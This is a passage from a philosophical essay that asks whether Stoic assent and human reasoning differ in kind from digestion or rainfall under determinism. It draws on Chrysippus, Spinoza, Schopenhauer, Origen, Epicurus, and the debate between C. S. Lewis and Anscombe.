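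Plutarch had a better objection. Chrysippus apparently said that god, too, gives people false impressions, intending people only to act on the impressions, not to assent to them. In that case, Plutarch replied, impressions are enough for action and assent is superfluous. Yet Chrysippus and a later Stoic, Antipater, had worked hard to prove to the skeptics of Plato's Academy that nobody acts without assenting. Chrysippus can't consistently hold both views. If an impression can make people act without their assent, Anna may have gone to the landing the way a hungry dog goes to its meat.

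### What the comparison proves

Anna and Ben responded differently, so the announcement alone did not determine their responses. Braicovich (2009), in *Asentimiento y "lo que dependen de nosotros"*, states the condition that Chrysippus seems to have drawn from this. An action depends on me if it results from my assent and the impression was not a sufficient cause of that assent, even though fate had settled from eternity that I would give it.

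Braicovich adds that the condition can't require a power to do the opposite. A Stoic sage's knowledge is unshakable, so a sage who has assented to a truth will never assent to its denial. If only changeable assents depended on us, fools' assents would depend on them but sages' would not.

The reasoning about Anna and Ben also applies to digestion. Suppose each of them drinks a glass of milk. Anna digests it without trouble, but Ben gets cramps because his body makes too little of the enzyme lactase. The milk alone does not determine the outcome, since the result also depends on the state of each body. Rain is similar, because a cold front that brings heavy rain from moist air may bring none from dry air. So an assent can meet Chrysippus's condition about outside causes without differing in that respect from digestion.

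Alexander complained that the cylinder comparison fits things with and without reason equally well, and Kant later mocked the same idea with a turnspit. Šuster thinks such critics misunderstand its purpose. He concedes that the comparison is not an argument and gives little help to anyone who doesn't already believe that the cylinder rolls because of its own nature. It is meant to separate causes that normally act together, much as an investigator who traces a fire to a short circuit treats the oxygen in the room as background. Chrysippus's opponents had charged that fate forces assent on people from outside. The comparison shows how an outside event can start a process without being the main explanation of how it continues, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that the cylinder lacks reason.

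This is probably a correct account of what Chrysippus was doing. He uses the cylinder to dispute the step in the argument Cicero reports which holds that the cause of our impulses does not lie in us. But the same reply can be made for anything with a nature of its own, including a stomach, which nobody forces to digest. The parity argument has no premise about force, so a critic can grant the whole reply and still ask how assent differs from digestion.

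Chrysippus's opponents had the same difficulty. Carneades, a head of the Academy in the second century BCE, denied that our volitions have external, antecedent causes. Cicero explains that this doesn't make them uncaused. When people say that someone wants something "without cause", they mean only that nothing outside caused it, just as they call a jar empty when it has no wine or water in it, not when it contains a perfect vacuum. The cause of a voluntary movement is its own nature. Cicero compares this to an atom, which falls through empty space because of its own weight. Carneades rejected Stoic fate, but his account of the will also relies on an inner source, and the atom has one too.

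A further objection is that Anna did not choose the dispositions that led her to assent. This repeats, one step further back, the argument that Chrysippus was answering. As Šuster notes, that argument has much the same form as a well-known modern one against free will: if something is not up to a person, and the person's action is a consequence of it, then the action is not up to the person either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus* includes an example that casts doubt on this form of argument. If someone rolls a double one, the result was not up to them, and it follows from the result that they were playing dice, but playing may well have been up to them.

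The example shows that a person can lack control over one fact and still control another that logically follows from it. It is less convincing about causes, because the double one didn't cause the decision to play, whereas Anna's upbringing helped cause her trust in the radio. Chrysippus could accept this, since he claimed only that people's actions come from their natures, not that they create those natures from nothing.

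### Inside the body and inside the mind

Šuster describes "cozy Clara", who stays in bed after her alarm rings because she is comfortable. He contrasts her with someone who misses work because of chains, a locked door or an illness. Chains and doors are outside the person, but a fever is as much inside Clara as her laziness is. So "inner" has to mean more than "inside the body", or staying in bed with a fever would be Clara's doing in the same sense as staying in bed out of laziness.

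Sakezles, in *Aristotle and Chrysippus on the Psychology of Human Action*, explains that Aristotle calls an action voluntary if its origin is in the agent and the agent knows what he is doing. The origin is in the agent only if one of his desires causes the action. By this test, a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily. He would never want to do it in fair weather, but when he must choose between the cargo and the crew, he wants to save the crew, and this desire moves his arms. Aristotle also denies that attractive things force people to act. People do everything for the sake of something that seems pleasant or noble, so if such things compelled them, every action would be compulsory.

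This excludes digestion and fevers, since Anna's desire for breakfast may cause her to eat but does not break down the bread. It doesn't single out reason, because Aristotle held that animals and small children also act voluntarily. A cat that torments a mouse wants to do so and, in the required sense, knows what it is doing. Aristotle reserved the term "choice" for what adults do when they deliberate and then desire what they have decided on.

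Sakezles compares Aristotle's view with the Stoic view that an action is up to us if it comes about "through us", by our own impulse and assent. She thinks the two theories hold adults responsible for the same actions. In the Stoic theory, impulse supplies the inner origin, and assent supplies the awareness of what one is doing. Both theories require more than an inner origin. Aristotle adds desire and knowledge, and then deliberation, and the Stoics add assent. Digestion also happens inside us, so if assent differs from it, the difference must lie in what assenting involves, such as judging whether an impression is true.

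An act of reason may still have to come from within the person who acts. If a friend had worked out the route and steered Anna to the landing by the elbow, the conclusion would have been the friend's.

### Spinoza's thinking stone

Aristotle compared a person with a settled bad character to someone who has thrown a stone. The thrower could have kept hold of it, but he can't call it back. In the seventeenth century the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, a determinist, imagined a stone in flight that could think.

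In a letter of 1674 (Letter 58), Spinoza defined a free thing as one that exists and acts solely from the necessity of its own nature, and a compelled thing as one that something else determines to exist and act in a fixed way. This definition makes an inner source an explicit and extremely strict criterion for freedom. Spinoza thought that God meets it completely. A moving stone does not, because an outside push gave it its motion, and he considered that motion compelled even after the push has stopped. Chrysippus, by contrast, had attributed the motion of a very similar stone to its shape.

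Suppose, Spinoza continued, that the stone can think and knows it is striving to keep moving. Since it is aware only of its striving, it will believe that it is completely free and that it flies only because it wants to. People believe they are free, he said, because they too are conscious of their desires but ignorant of the causes. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk thinks he is freely saying things he will later wish he hadn't.

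This is a strong answer to Oenomaus, who had relied on people's direct awareness of acting voluntarily. The stone has that awareness too, but is wrong about what it implies. The stone is less successful as a picture of reasoning, because it draws no conclusions and would land in the same place even if it thought nothing. Anna, by contrast, would not have gone to the landing if she had thought the bridge was open.

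Spinoza could have replied with the view in his *Ethics* (1677) that minds don't move bodies and bodies don't cause thoughts. On this view, ideas follow from other ideas in the same order as the corresponding bodily events. Anna's conclusion would then come from her earlier ideas, and the stone would be a deliberately simplified case with hardly any ideas in it. But in that case, the stone example illustrates ignorance of causes and is little help in understanding inference.

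The *Ethics* also makes acting from one's own nature a matter of degree. A mind is active to the extent that its ideas are adequate, which means roughly that it fully understands why they are true. A shopper who sees why eight euros won't cover the bill comes fairly close. Anna got her information from the radio, and Spinoza placed hearsay in the lowest kind of knowledge, so her mind would count as largely passive in concluding that she must take the ferry. This is an odd result if the question is whether she was reasoning, because she drew the right conclusion from what she had heard. Taken strictly, Spinoza's condition excludes much ordinary inference, which makes it far harder to meet than Chrysippus's condition about outside causes, which even a stone could meet.

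### Schopenhauer's water

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) mentioned Spinoza's stone in *The World as Will and Representation* and added that the stone would be right, because he believed that what people know in themselves as will is also the stone's inner nature. His *Prize Essay on the Freedom of the Will* (1839) drew finer distinctions, dividing causes into three kinds.

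A *cause* in the narrow sense acts on lifeless bodies. Its effect is proportional to it, and the body it acts on reacts equally. A *stimulus* acts on plants and on the vegetative processes of animals. Its effect is not proportional to it, since a little more warmth can speed up a plant's growth and slightly more can kill it. A *motive* acts through cognition, so the animal only has to notice it. It need not touch the animal or last for any particular time. Schopenhauer thought that other animals respond to what is in front of them, whereas human beings also respond to abstract thoughts about what is absent or in the future. Rain therefore has a cause in the narrow sense, digestion a stimulus, and Anna's decision a motive.

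He held that all three kinds necessitate their effects equally. A person cannot get up from a chair without a motive, just as a billiard ball cannot start moving until something strikes it, and once the motive is strong enough, the person gets up as inevitably as the ball rolls. He also held that every cause needs something with a nature of its own to act on. When the cause is a motive, that nature is the person's character, which he considered inborn and unchangeable. His billiard ball plays the same role as Chrysippus's cylinder, but he used it to deny that individual acts are free.

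Schopenhauer imagined a man who has finished work at six in the evening and thinks he could take a walk, go to the theater, visit a friend, or run off and never come back. Instead he goes home to his wife, and thinks he does so just as freely. Schopenhauer compared him to water that thinks it could make high waves, rush downhill or shoot into the air, but is choosing to stay calm in a pond. Water can do all of these things, but only in a storm, a riverbed or a fountain. Likewise, the man can run off only if he has a sufficient motive.

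Schopenhauer's comparison of the man to water is fair with respect to their abilities, but it leaves out that the man considers his possibilities and the water doesn't. This difference can matter even on Schopenhauer's own theory, because the man's thoughts about the theater and his wife are the motives that determine where he goes.

Whether his three kinds of cause differ in kind or only in degree depends on what one compares. All three necessitate their effects equally. Causes differ from stimuli in how proportionate the effect is to what produces it, but this difference doesn't match the line between lifeless and living things, since a small spark can set off a barrel of gunpowder and a pebble can start an avalanche. This part of his division looks like a difference of degree.

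Motives have a better claim to be different in kind, because people act on how they take things to be, which may not be how things are. If a closed bridge has reopened but the radio is repeating yesterday's news, Anna may still take the ferry because she believes the bridge is closed. By contrast, a fire that went out yesterday does not heat a pot today. Schopenhauer called motivation merely causality that passes through cognition, but cognition makes error possible, and this is more than an increase in complexity.

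A critic could reply that something similar happens in plants. Growers chill tulip bulbs so that they flower in midwinter, as if spring had come. But the bulb responds to real cold, and it has no belief about the season that could be wrong. A fly that lays its eggs on a flower smelling of rotten meat is a harder case, since it does seem to mistake the flower for something else. The boundary of cognition may be gradual, but wherever it lies, the fly is probably on the same side as Anna. So Schopenhauer's category of motives separates her from digestion and rain, but not from animals that can't reason.

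He might answer that only human beings have abstract motives. But he described deliberation as a conflict in which motives pull in different directions, like forces on a body, until the strongest wins. If that is all it is, Anna's deliberation differs only in degree from a dog's hesitation between two bowls. The description fits some decisions well, such as when Ben wants to cross the river but also wants to stay dry. It doesn't fit his distrust of the radio station, which is a reason not to believe that the bridge is closed just because the station says so. The distrust doesn't give him a wish to stay on this side of the river or pull against his wish to cross.

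## Passing judgment on impressions

Ben heard the same announcement as Anna but didn't believe it. A stomach can't doubt in this way, even when it brings up a bad piece of fish. The Stoics thought that only rational beings, meaning adult humans and gods, can consider how something appears to them and then accept or refuse it. If they were right, assent may differ from digestion in more than complexity and place, even if the past determines both.

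### From stones to people

A detailed version of the Stoic ranking of natural things survives in Origen's *De Principiis*, a work of Christian theology that Hahm, in *A Neglected Stoic Argument for Human Responsibility*, dates to about 220–225 CE. Origen, who was not a Stoic, borrowed the ranking to defend free will, so he may have emphasized its top level more than the Stoics did.

Stones and pieces of wood move only when something outside moves them. Plants move "out of themselves", meaning that they grow. Animals move "from themselves" when an impression arises in them and sets off an impulse. A spider has an impression of weaving, so it weaves, and Origen thinks nothing more is involved. Human beings also have reason, which judges impressions, accepting some and disapproving of others. In his view, we can't help which impressions outside events give us, but our reason determines how we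 use them.

Hahm points out that each kind of thing keeps the motions of the kinds below it. If Anna trips on the stairs, she falls as a stone would, and her hair grows much as grass does. But reason changes how the animal part of a person works. An adult's impulses depend on assent, so an adult never acts on an impression in quite the way a spider does. According to an ancient report cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, children acquire reason at about seven, and until then they act without assent, as dogs do.

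Unlike most Greek writers, the Stoics used the word "soul" only for what enables animals to perceive and move about. They assigned nutrition and growth to "nature", which plants have too. On this scale, Anna's digestion of her breakfast belongs to the nature she shares with plants.

Rain is harder to place, because Origen doesn't mention it. He counts fire as self-moving, and "perhaps" springs of water, so a Stoic might have put falling water a little above stones. But in a chapter for Coughlin, Leith and Lewis's *The Concept of Pneuma after Aristotle* (2020), Ian Hensley explains that the Stoics distinguished unified bodies, such as stones, plants and animals, from those whose parts are merely joined, such as ships, and those whose parts are separate, such as armies. A shower of rain looks more like an army, so as a whole it would have no place on the scale, though a single drop could be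 a unified body that falls as a stone does.

Chrysippus's cylinder doesn't distinguish digestion from assent, since both come from a thing's own nature. The scale separates them by the sort of nature they come from. But its steps may differ only in degree, and the physics behind it suggests that they do. The Stoics thought that *pneuma*, the warm breath of which souls consist, also runs through stones and plants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that things differ in how active this breath is and how it is organized. Origen himself says that hunting dogs and war-horses come close to reason. A critic could therefore quote the Stoics to argue that assent is only a more complex version of what goes on in a plant. If the top step differs in kind, the difference must lie in what people do with their impressions.

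### What there is to accept

When Anna hears the news, it appears to her *that the bridge is closed*. Shogry (2018), in *What do our impressions say?*, argues that for the Stoics such a sentence, perhaps a very long one, could state everything an adult's perceptual impression conveys. Other scholars think these impressions also have a sensory content that no sentence could state. Scholars on both sides generally agree that adults' impressions have some content that can be stated and that a dog's don't. A dog's impressions may still convey something, since it can associate a smell with a meal, but they give it nothing it could accept as true.

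A content of this kind has a denial, so more responses to it are possible. The Stoics seem to have thought that someone who takes a claim to be false both withholds assent from it and assents to its denial. Ben has only withheld assent. He believes neither that the bridge is closed nor that it is open, which is why he walks down to look. The stomach that brings up the fish has rejected it, in a sense. But the fish has no denial for the stomach to accept instead, and because a fish is neither true nor false, the stomach can't keep it down while leaving open whether it is true.

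The content of an impression can also combine with other contents in an argument. "If the bridge is closed, I must take the ferry; the bridge is closed; therefore I must take the ferry" has the form of the first of the five basic arguments in Stoic logic. Reasoning this way takes more than saying the right words, since a parrot could learn to squawk "bridge closed" without taking anything to be true. The Stoics therefore located reason in thought that has the structure of language, whether or not it is spoken.

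Shogry also argues that people's concepts shape their impressions. He imagines Amy and John listening to Mozart on the radio. Amy, a music theorist, hears the second movement of the clarinet concerto, in D major. John hears something slow and perhaps sad. On a rival reading of the Stoics, the two have the same impression and only interpret it differently afterwards. If Shogry is right, people use reason even before they accept or refuse an impression. Amy probably can't help recognizing the concerto, but she recognizes it because of what she has learned. This is awkward for Origen, who located reason's contribution in what people do with their impressions. It fits determinism fairly well, because Amy uses reason even though nobody supposes she has a choice.

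### Contents that cause nothing

The Stoics called what Anna accepts a "sayable" (*lekton*, plural *lekta*). A sayable is what someone says or thinks, rather than the sound of the words or the state of the thinker's mind. Some sayables are true or false, while others, such as questions and commands, are neither.

The Stoics class sayables as incorporeal, along with time, place and void. This is a problem for explaining Anna's behavior by what she thought, because Stoic causes are always bodies. When a knife cuts flesh, the knife and the flesh are both bodies, but what the knife makes true of the flesh, that it is cut, is a sayable. Sayables are therefore involved in causation only as effects, and Vogt explicitly says that they are not causes.

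In Anna's kitchen, the radio moved the air, the air moved something in her ears, and the movement reached her bodily mind. Her impression is that mind in a certain state, and it can move other bodies. The impression's content, that the bridge is closed, can't move anything. A critic of the Stoics could object that if the content has no effect, perhaps the physical state of Anna's mind set her legs going, and what that state meant made no difference. This objection is close to the parity argument's premise that the causes of assent operate regardless of anyone's reasons.

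Notes for a University of Vermont course, *CLAS 196/PHIL196*, raise a related puzzle in a discussion marked as speculative. Assent is an event in a bodily mind, so it seems people can assent only to something bodily, such as an impression. But what they accept as true is a proposition.

The Stoics could reply that Anna accepts the impression's content by assenting to the impression, so nothing has to touch the sayable. Shogry compares an impression to a map, which can represent mountains and water without being craggy or wet. A walker who follows a map responds to ink on paper. Nobody thinks what the map represents is a further object that steers the walker's feet, though a map that showed the path elsewhere would have different ink.

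The comparison helps, but it doesn't explain how the ink and the path are connected. Shogry notes that, for the Stoics, people with different concepts also have physically different minds, so an expert's mind may alter differently from an amateur's in front of the same painting. But he adds that the Stoics, or at least those who followed Chrysippus, took no precise view of how what an impression represents relates to the physical change in the mind. They could say that hearing "closed" physically changed Anna's mind differently than hearing "open" would have, but they had no account of whether she set off for the landing because of what the word meant.

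### One cause and many causes

This problem is different from that of how an immaterial mind could move a body. The Stoics thought that nothing immaterial could move a body, and concluded that the soul must be a body. Cleanthes, who headed the school between Zeno and Chrysippus, pointed out that the soul feels pain when the body is wounded and that the cheeks go red when the soul is ashamed. Chrysippus argued that soul and body are in contact until they separate at death, and that only bodies can be in contact. In Hensley's account, the two blend so completely that every part of a living body, however small, contains both. For a Stoic, then, the question of how Anna's decision moved her legs was about how one body moved another that it pervaded.

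According to Vogt, the Stoics had a different puzzle. They said that one cause, which they called god or reason, brings about everything, but also that stones, plants, animals and people jointly cause the movements of the world. In her example, Mara comes home early because she is concerned for her dog, Fred. A Stoic would ask how Mara's concern fits into the physical world, but would ask the same about Fred's running to the door and the trees growing in the park. The answer in every case is that the one cause is present in the many. Mara's reason is a portion of the world's reason, so the world's reason does not compete with her as a second mover when she decides to come home.

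Plotinus complained that decisions caused by a universal soul would not be ours, but Vogt denies that the Stoic god reasons through people. A human mind is inferior to god's and can make mistakes that god's can't. If the radio is wrong and Anna believes it, the error is hers. It is hard to see how a human mind that is a portion of perfect reason can reason badly, and Vogt regards this as the puzzle the Stoics never solved.

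### Without a rational cosmos

The Stoics therefore distinguished acts of reason from other physical processes without placing reason outside nature. On their theory, Anna's conclusion is as bodily and as firmly determined as the rain. But the theory depends on a living, rational cosmos, which most modern determinists reject. Sapolsky's chain of hormones, genes and ancestors includes many people who reasoned, but no cosmic reason that arranged the chain.

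The premise explained why a movement of warm breath in someone's chest should count as reasoning, since the breath was already a piece of reason. It also gave the Stoics grounds for expecting thought to fit the world, because they believed that language naturally matches a rational order of things. And it let them dismiss the idea that the causes of assent operate without regard to reasons. Without the premise, a determinist has to explain in some other way how reasons came into a world that, for most of its history, contained no one capable of having them.

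Much of the account still survives. Anna has an impression that can be true or false. She can accept it, reject it or leave the matter open, and what she does depends partly on what else she believes. This description doesn't mention god or breath, and it would be just as accurate if she thinks with nerve cells in her head. Chrysippus mistakenly located the mind in the chest, but that error is about the organ, not what it does. Neither being complicated nor being inside a body makes something right or wrong about a bridge, so a defender of the parity argument still has to explain this difference away.

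A critic might try to find contents in much simpler things. A barometer's needle, for example, can point to "rain" and be wrong. But a barometer can't show rain and also reject that reading, whereas Ben can have the impression that the bridge is closed and not believe it. Suppose a ship carries two barometers and a mechanism that stops using either one's readings if its needle starts jumping about. The mechanism is more like Ben, who disregards a radio station that has been wrong before.

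A Stoic would probably answer that the mechanism has no concepts, so nothing appears to it *as* bad weather. This seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes something a concept. The Stoics defined reason as a collection of concepts, and they could say that something is a concept because of its place in a portion of the world's reason. A determinist who rejects the rational cosmos needs another account of why Ben's states are concepts and the mechanism's settings aren't.

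### Believing without thinking about it

Most assent involves no weighing of two sides, although Origen calls reason a judge and an investigator. Someone standing in a sunny field at noon accepts that it is day without deliberating, and the Stoics counted this as assent. Diogenes Laertius, who compiled lives of the ancient philosophers, reports their view that some sense impressions come with "yielding and assent". But if assent is a kind of yielding, perhaps it is only what happens when an impression presses hard enough on the mind, much as wax takes a dent.

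Suppose a message on Anna's phone wakes her with the news about the bridge, and she believes it without examining it, before she is fully awake. The Stoics could not dismiss such cases as rare, because they defined ignorance as "changeable and weak assent" and thought that everyone except the wise was ignorant. Since not even the heads of the school claimed to be wise, nearly all assent must have been weak. If weak assent is mere yielding, then almost everyone yields to impressions as wax does, rather than judging them.

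Origen discusses people who say they couldn't resist an outside cause. He describes a man who has resolved to be chaste but gives in when a woman tempts him. Another man, with more training, feels the same attraction but uses reason to drive it off. Origen concludes that the woman was not a complete cause of the first man's lapse. He also argues that people aren't bound by their constitutions, since teaching has made savage men gentle and bad company has ruined respectable ones in middle age.

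None of this refutes determinism. The two men might differ as a cylinder differs from a cone, and the teaching and the bad company are causes too. Hahm notices a similar gap in an argument from Origen's later treatise *On Prayer*. Origen doesn't consider the determinist reply that outside causes also affect the inner mechanism that produces impulses.

Origen's description is more useful. He says that people who give in approve of something "on account of some specious arguments". Something seemed to the first man to count in favor of giving in, perhaps that one lapse would do no harm, so he was not simply overpowered. His giving in therefore differs from wax taking the mark of a ring, because nothing seems true to the wax.

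Even the hastiest assent can contradict another belief. If Anna, half asleep, accepts that the bridge is closed, she will say no when someone asks whether she can drive across. If she also believes that her sister is driving across at that moment, her beliefs conflict, and at least one of them is false. Two dents in a piece of wax can't contradict each other in this way, though they can overlap or spoil each other.

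The phrase "passing judgment" conflates examining an impression with taking it to be true. People often skip the examination, but they can't believe anything without taking it to be true, and that is all assent requires. Alexander, who tied what is up to us to deliberation, wanted more than assent, but a person who believes something in haste has still assented to it.

Examining an impression also differs from resisting it with more force. Shogry argues in *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth* that someone who has mastered recognizing the limits of their own state of mind can assent only to trustworthy impressions, even when untrustworthy ones feel exactly the same. If such a person woke to Anna's message, they might find it just as convincing as she did, but they would withhold assent because they knew they were half asleep. A defender of the wax comparison can reply that this person's mind is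 a harder wax, but the "hardness" is then a belief about being half asleep, and the comparison no longer explains anything.

Some later Stoics made this kind of self-understanding the mark of a rational being. According to Hahm, Epictetus, who taught in the first and second centuries CE, used the same word for following an argument, grasping what a word means and understanding how one uses one's own impressions. This is an attractive ideal, but it is too strict as a test for every act of reason, because Anna can work out that she needs the ferry while paying attention only to the river and the time.

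Assent alone, on the other hand, is too little. The Stoics allowed that a drunk man can accept something that happens to be true. Suppose he becomes convinced that the bridge is closed, and by luck it is. He has taken a claim to be true, which a stomach does not do, but he may have had no ground for it. He might also believe, separately, that he must take the ferry. He would then have assented to everything Anna assented to, without concluding from the bridge's closing that he must take the ferry.

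## Whether determinism undermines reasoning itself

On the ferry, another passenger tells Anna that her decision to board was no different in kind from the rain falling on the deck. She disagrees, so he explains the four premises of the parity argument, and when she still disagrees, he complains that she has overlooked the third. He wants Anna to accept his conclusion because his premises support it, and he thinks she is reasoning badly if she doesn't. He would not criticize the rain this way, so he seems to rely on the distinction he denies between her reasoning and the rain.

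This charge applies to someone who believes that assent is like fire and stones, not to Alexander and the other ancient critics, who made the comparison only to discredit a theory they rejected. Philosophers have also brought the charge against determinism itself, but there it is much harder to establish.

### Epicurus on debating necessity

Epicurus (341–270 BCE), who taught that everything consists of atoms and empty space, made the charge that determinism undermines reasoning in Book 25 of *On Nature*. The book survives only in damaged papyri from Herculaneum. He was arguing against people who, like the earlier atomist Democritus, held that everything happens by necessity.

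A short version of the argument survives as number 40 of the Vatican Sayings, a collection of Epicurean maxims. According to this saying, someone who says that everything happens by necessity cannot criticize someone who denies it, because by his own account the denial also happens by necessity. As it stands, this is not very convincing, because a teacher can correct a child's sum without blaming the child, even knowing that the child couldn't have done better. But the teacher still treats the sum as something that can be right or wrong, and nobody treats ordinary physical events such as rain that way.

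The longer version starts from Epicurus's observation that people "rebuke, oppose, and reform each other" as if the cause lay partly in themselves, and not only in their inborn makeup and surroundings (translated in Bobzien 2006, *Moral responsibility and moral development in Epicurus’ philosophy*). Someone who argues that everything is necessary does the same when he takes credit for reasoning correctly and holds his opponent responsible for talking nonsense. He can add that necessity makes him argue like this, and that necessity makes him add it, and so on without end. Epicurus replied that this doesn't help the determinist as long as he keeps offering arguments and taking credit for the good ones.

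The determinist could stop treating people as responsible for how they reason, but then he would have to stop debating. Or he could go on as before and call "necessity" what everyone else calls our own doing, in which case, Epicurus says, he is "merely changing a name". The word is normally useful. Telling Anna that a storm has made the crossing impossible, for example, may save her a cold wait at the landing, but telling her that she will necessarily think whatever she ends up thinking gives her no advice.

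Epicurus allowed that his opponent could do more than change a name by showing that people are wrong to think of themselves as causes, but he didn't expect this to succeed. Bobzien explains that Epicurus counted people's idea of themselves as causes as a "preconception", a true general notion formed from repeated experience, in this case from seeing one another praised and blamed. This is the weakest part of his case, because a practice of blaming can rest on a mistake, as it did when people in early modern Europe blamed their neighbors for hailstorms.

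The complaint about names is fair against the passenger, who says that there is no important difference between reasoning and raining but still reasons with Anna as everyone else does. It isn't fair to determinism as defined in terms of H, L and P. The claim that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail Anna's conclusion is a large claim about the past, not a new label for her conclusion. Someone can make it while agreeing that Anna was reasoning and the rain was not. Epicurus's argument would work against this person only if a determined event could not also be a piece of reasoning, and scholars disagree about whether Epicurus thought that.

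### An emergent self or an arrangement of atoms

Part of the difficulty is that Epicurus did not mean by "necessity" what we now mean by determinism. According to Bobzien, he recognized three influences on behavior: a person's original constitution, the environment, and the person. An action results from necessity when constitution and environment together determine it. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus attributes some events to necessity, some to chance and some to us. The text has a gap here, and Moretti (2025) proposes a new restoration in *Epicurus and the Rejection of Determinism*. In Moretti's view, Epicurus denied only that all events are necessary, not that some are.

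David Sedley argued in 1983 that Epicurus believed in an emergent self with powers that nobody could deduce from the behavior of its atoms. Keršys (2022), in *Epicurus’ Swerve and the Randomness Objection to Free Will*, accepts most of this and holds that the mind can act on its own atoms, but doesn't think it can steer their random swerves. One fragment seems to support Sedley. It says that the nature of their atoms contributes nothing to some of people's behavior, and that their "developments" bear all or most of the responsibility. If Sedley is right, Epicurus was attacking determinism itself, since a reasoner must be able to do things that the motions of atoms do not determine.

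O'Keefe finds no clear statement of such powers in the text. He takes the main thesis to be that people cannot consistently argue against their conception of themselves as rational agents, and that reason allows them to reform their characters and control their actions. All of this could be true even if reason is only an arrangement of atoms and has earlier causes. This fits well with Bobzien's account of beliefs as structures of atoms in the mind that let some outside influences in and keep others out. The "atoms" in Sedley's fragment may then be only the ones a person starts life with. A toddler throws a tantrum over a toy because of how she was born, whereas an adult who still has tantrums over trivial things does so partly because of what she believes. Bobzien adds that, as far as the evidence goes, Epicurus thought a person in exactly the same state of mind would always respond to the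 same thing in the same way.

Keršys objects that O'Keefe begs the question by calling determined reasoning genuine. Libertarians, who believe in free will and think determinism would rule it out, count reasoning as genuine only if it makes people responsible for what they do. But this is a strange test for reasoning, since nobody praises or blames Anna for her inference. The objection is stronger against the idea that people shape their own characters, because if that shaping also has earlier causes, it isn't obvious in what sense the shaping is theirs.

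O'Keefe's reading of the argument about debating seems better. Atoms don't appear in that argument, and it would work equally well against someone who thought people are made of warm breath.

### Lewis's argument of 1947

C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the best-known modern version of the charge in *Miracles* (1947). He was arguing against naturalism, the view that nothing exists except nature, which he described as one interlocked system. Lewis thought that under naturalism every event is a necessary product of the whole system, so his target includes determinism. It also includes the claim that the system itself is not rational, which the Stoics would have rejected.

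His argument has four steps:

1. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
2. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, and this includes the thoughts that lead people to naturalism.
4. A theory that implies that no thought is valid destroys its own credentials, so nobody should accept it.

Lewis used "valid" to describe, roughly, a thought that gives real insight into how things are. He supported (2) with two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In the first, the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the second, the dog is black, and a black dog bit the man as a child. The first explanation supports his belief and the second discredits it. Similarly, people stop listening to a man who says that the house is full of snakes once they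 learn that he has delirium tremens. Lewis concluded that everyone already applies (2) to particular thoughts, and that it would be absurd not to apply it to human thought as a whole.

He objected that atoms simply make a person think in a certain way, rather than producing beliefs by "honestly arguing with me". He did not object to their being material, and he did not think that less regular matter would help. He mentioned the suggestion that the smallest particles move at random but declined to base anything on it.

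The argument resembles the parity argument, except that (1) replaces the premise that causes operating without regard to reasons fully account for every determined event. But Lewis argued in the opposite direction, assuming that people reason and concluding that nature can't be all there is.

### Anscombe's reply

On February 2, 1948, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein, read a reply to Lewis at the Socratic Club in Oxford. She was a devout Catholic and was not defending naturalism. In *Critical Reread of a Debate*, Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh list her basic criticisms: Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones, had raised a skeptical threat he wasn't entitled to raise, and had overlooked that there are several types of "full" explanation.

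Irrational causes of belief include prejudice, wishful thinking and delirium. People distrust beliefs that come from them because they know from experience that such causes tend to produce mistakes. A movement of ions in a nerve cell is non-rational rather than irrational, meaning that it is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Both of Lewis's explanations of the man's fear of the dog would involve such movements, so the movements can't be what discredits one of the explanations. Lewis's rule is plausible for delirium and childhood bites, but naturalism implies only that thoughts have non-rational causes, and his examples give no reason to extend the rule to those.

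Anscombe objected to skepticism about reasoning because people learn what "valid" means by learning to tell good arguments from bad ones. Asking whether reasoning as such is valid is therefore asking "about the validity of valid reasoning" (Anscombe, quoted in Smilde 2011, *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles*). A naturalist can distinguish the two explanations of the man's fear as well as anyone else. This is a good reply to Lewis, who thought that people do reason well. It would not satisfy a thorough skeptic, since people can have working tests for a distinction that corresponds to nothing, as they did for witches.

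The criticism that matters most for the parity argument concerns explanation. Anscombe warned that words like "because", "why" and "explanation" are ambiguous. If a physiologist asks why Anna believes that she must take the ferry, the answer might be a complete account of what happened in her ears and brain. If her sister asks the same question, the answer is that the bridge is closed and there is no other way across. The physiologist treats the belief as an event and wants to know what caused it, while the sister treats it as a conclusion and wants to know what supports it. The belief is reasonable if it follows from Anna's grounds, and even a complete account of her brain has no bearing on whether it does.

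So "fully account for" in the third premise of the parity argument is ambiguous too. Causes that operate without regard to reasons may fully explain how an event came about without showing whether someone had good grounds. If the premise means only that such causes fully explain how the event came about, a critic can't use it to show that there were no grounds.

But Anscombe's distinction leaves out the difference between having a good ground for a belief and believing for that reason. Suppose the man who is afraid of black dogs has also seen the muzzle, and mentions it whenever someone asks why he thinks the dog is dangerous. The muzzle supports his belief, but he may still believe it only because of the bite. He would then have a good ground without believing for that reason. Examining his argument can't settle this, since the argument would be the same in either case. The answer depends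 on how the ground is connected with his belief, and that sounds like a question about causes after all.

### Lewis's second version

Lewis accepted some of the criticism at once, admitting in a note printed with Anscombe's paper that "valid" had been a bad word for what he meant. In 1959, while preparing a new edition of *Miracles*, he replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones. Smilde counted twelve uses of "irrational" in the old chapter and none in the new one, which uses "non-rational" instead.

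The new chapter, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism* (1960), begins its revised argument by distinguishing two senses of "because". The word can introduce a cause, as when the family says that Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday. It can also introduce a ground for believing something, rather than a cause, as when they say that he must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet, and he always gets up early.

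Lewis then argued that a train of thought needs both connections. Its conclusion must follow from its grounds, or it could be true only by luck. The thinking is also an event, and under naturalism every event has a cause. Yet having a cause is so different from having a ground that people treat the two as competing explanations of a belief. They dismiss an opinion by saying that someone holds it because he is a capitalist or a hypochondriac. Lewis says they are implying that, because causes work inevitably, the belief would have had to arise "whether it had grounds ...".

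This implication repeats the mistake in the lazy argument. Even if the causes of Anna's belief guaranteed it, it doesn't follow that she would have had it without her grounds.

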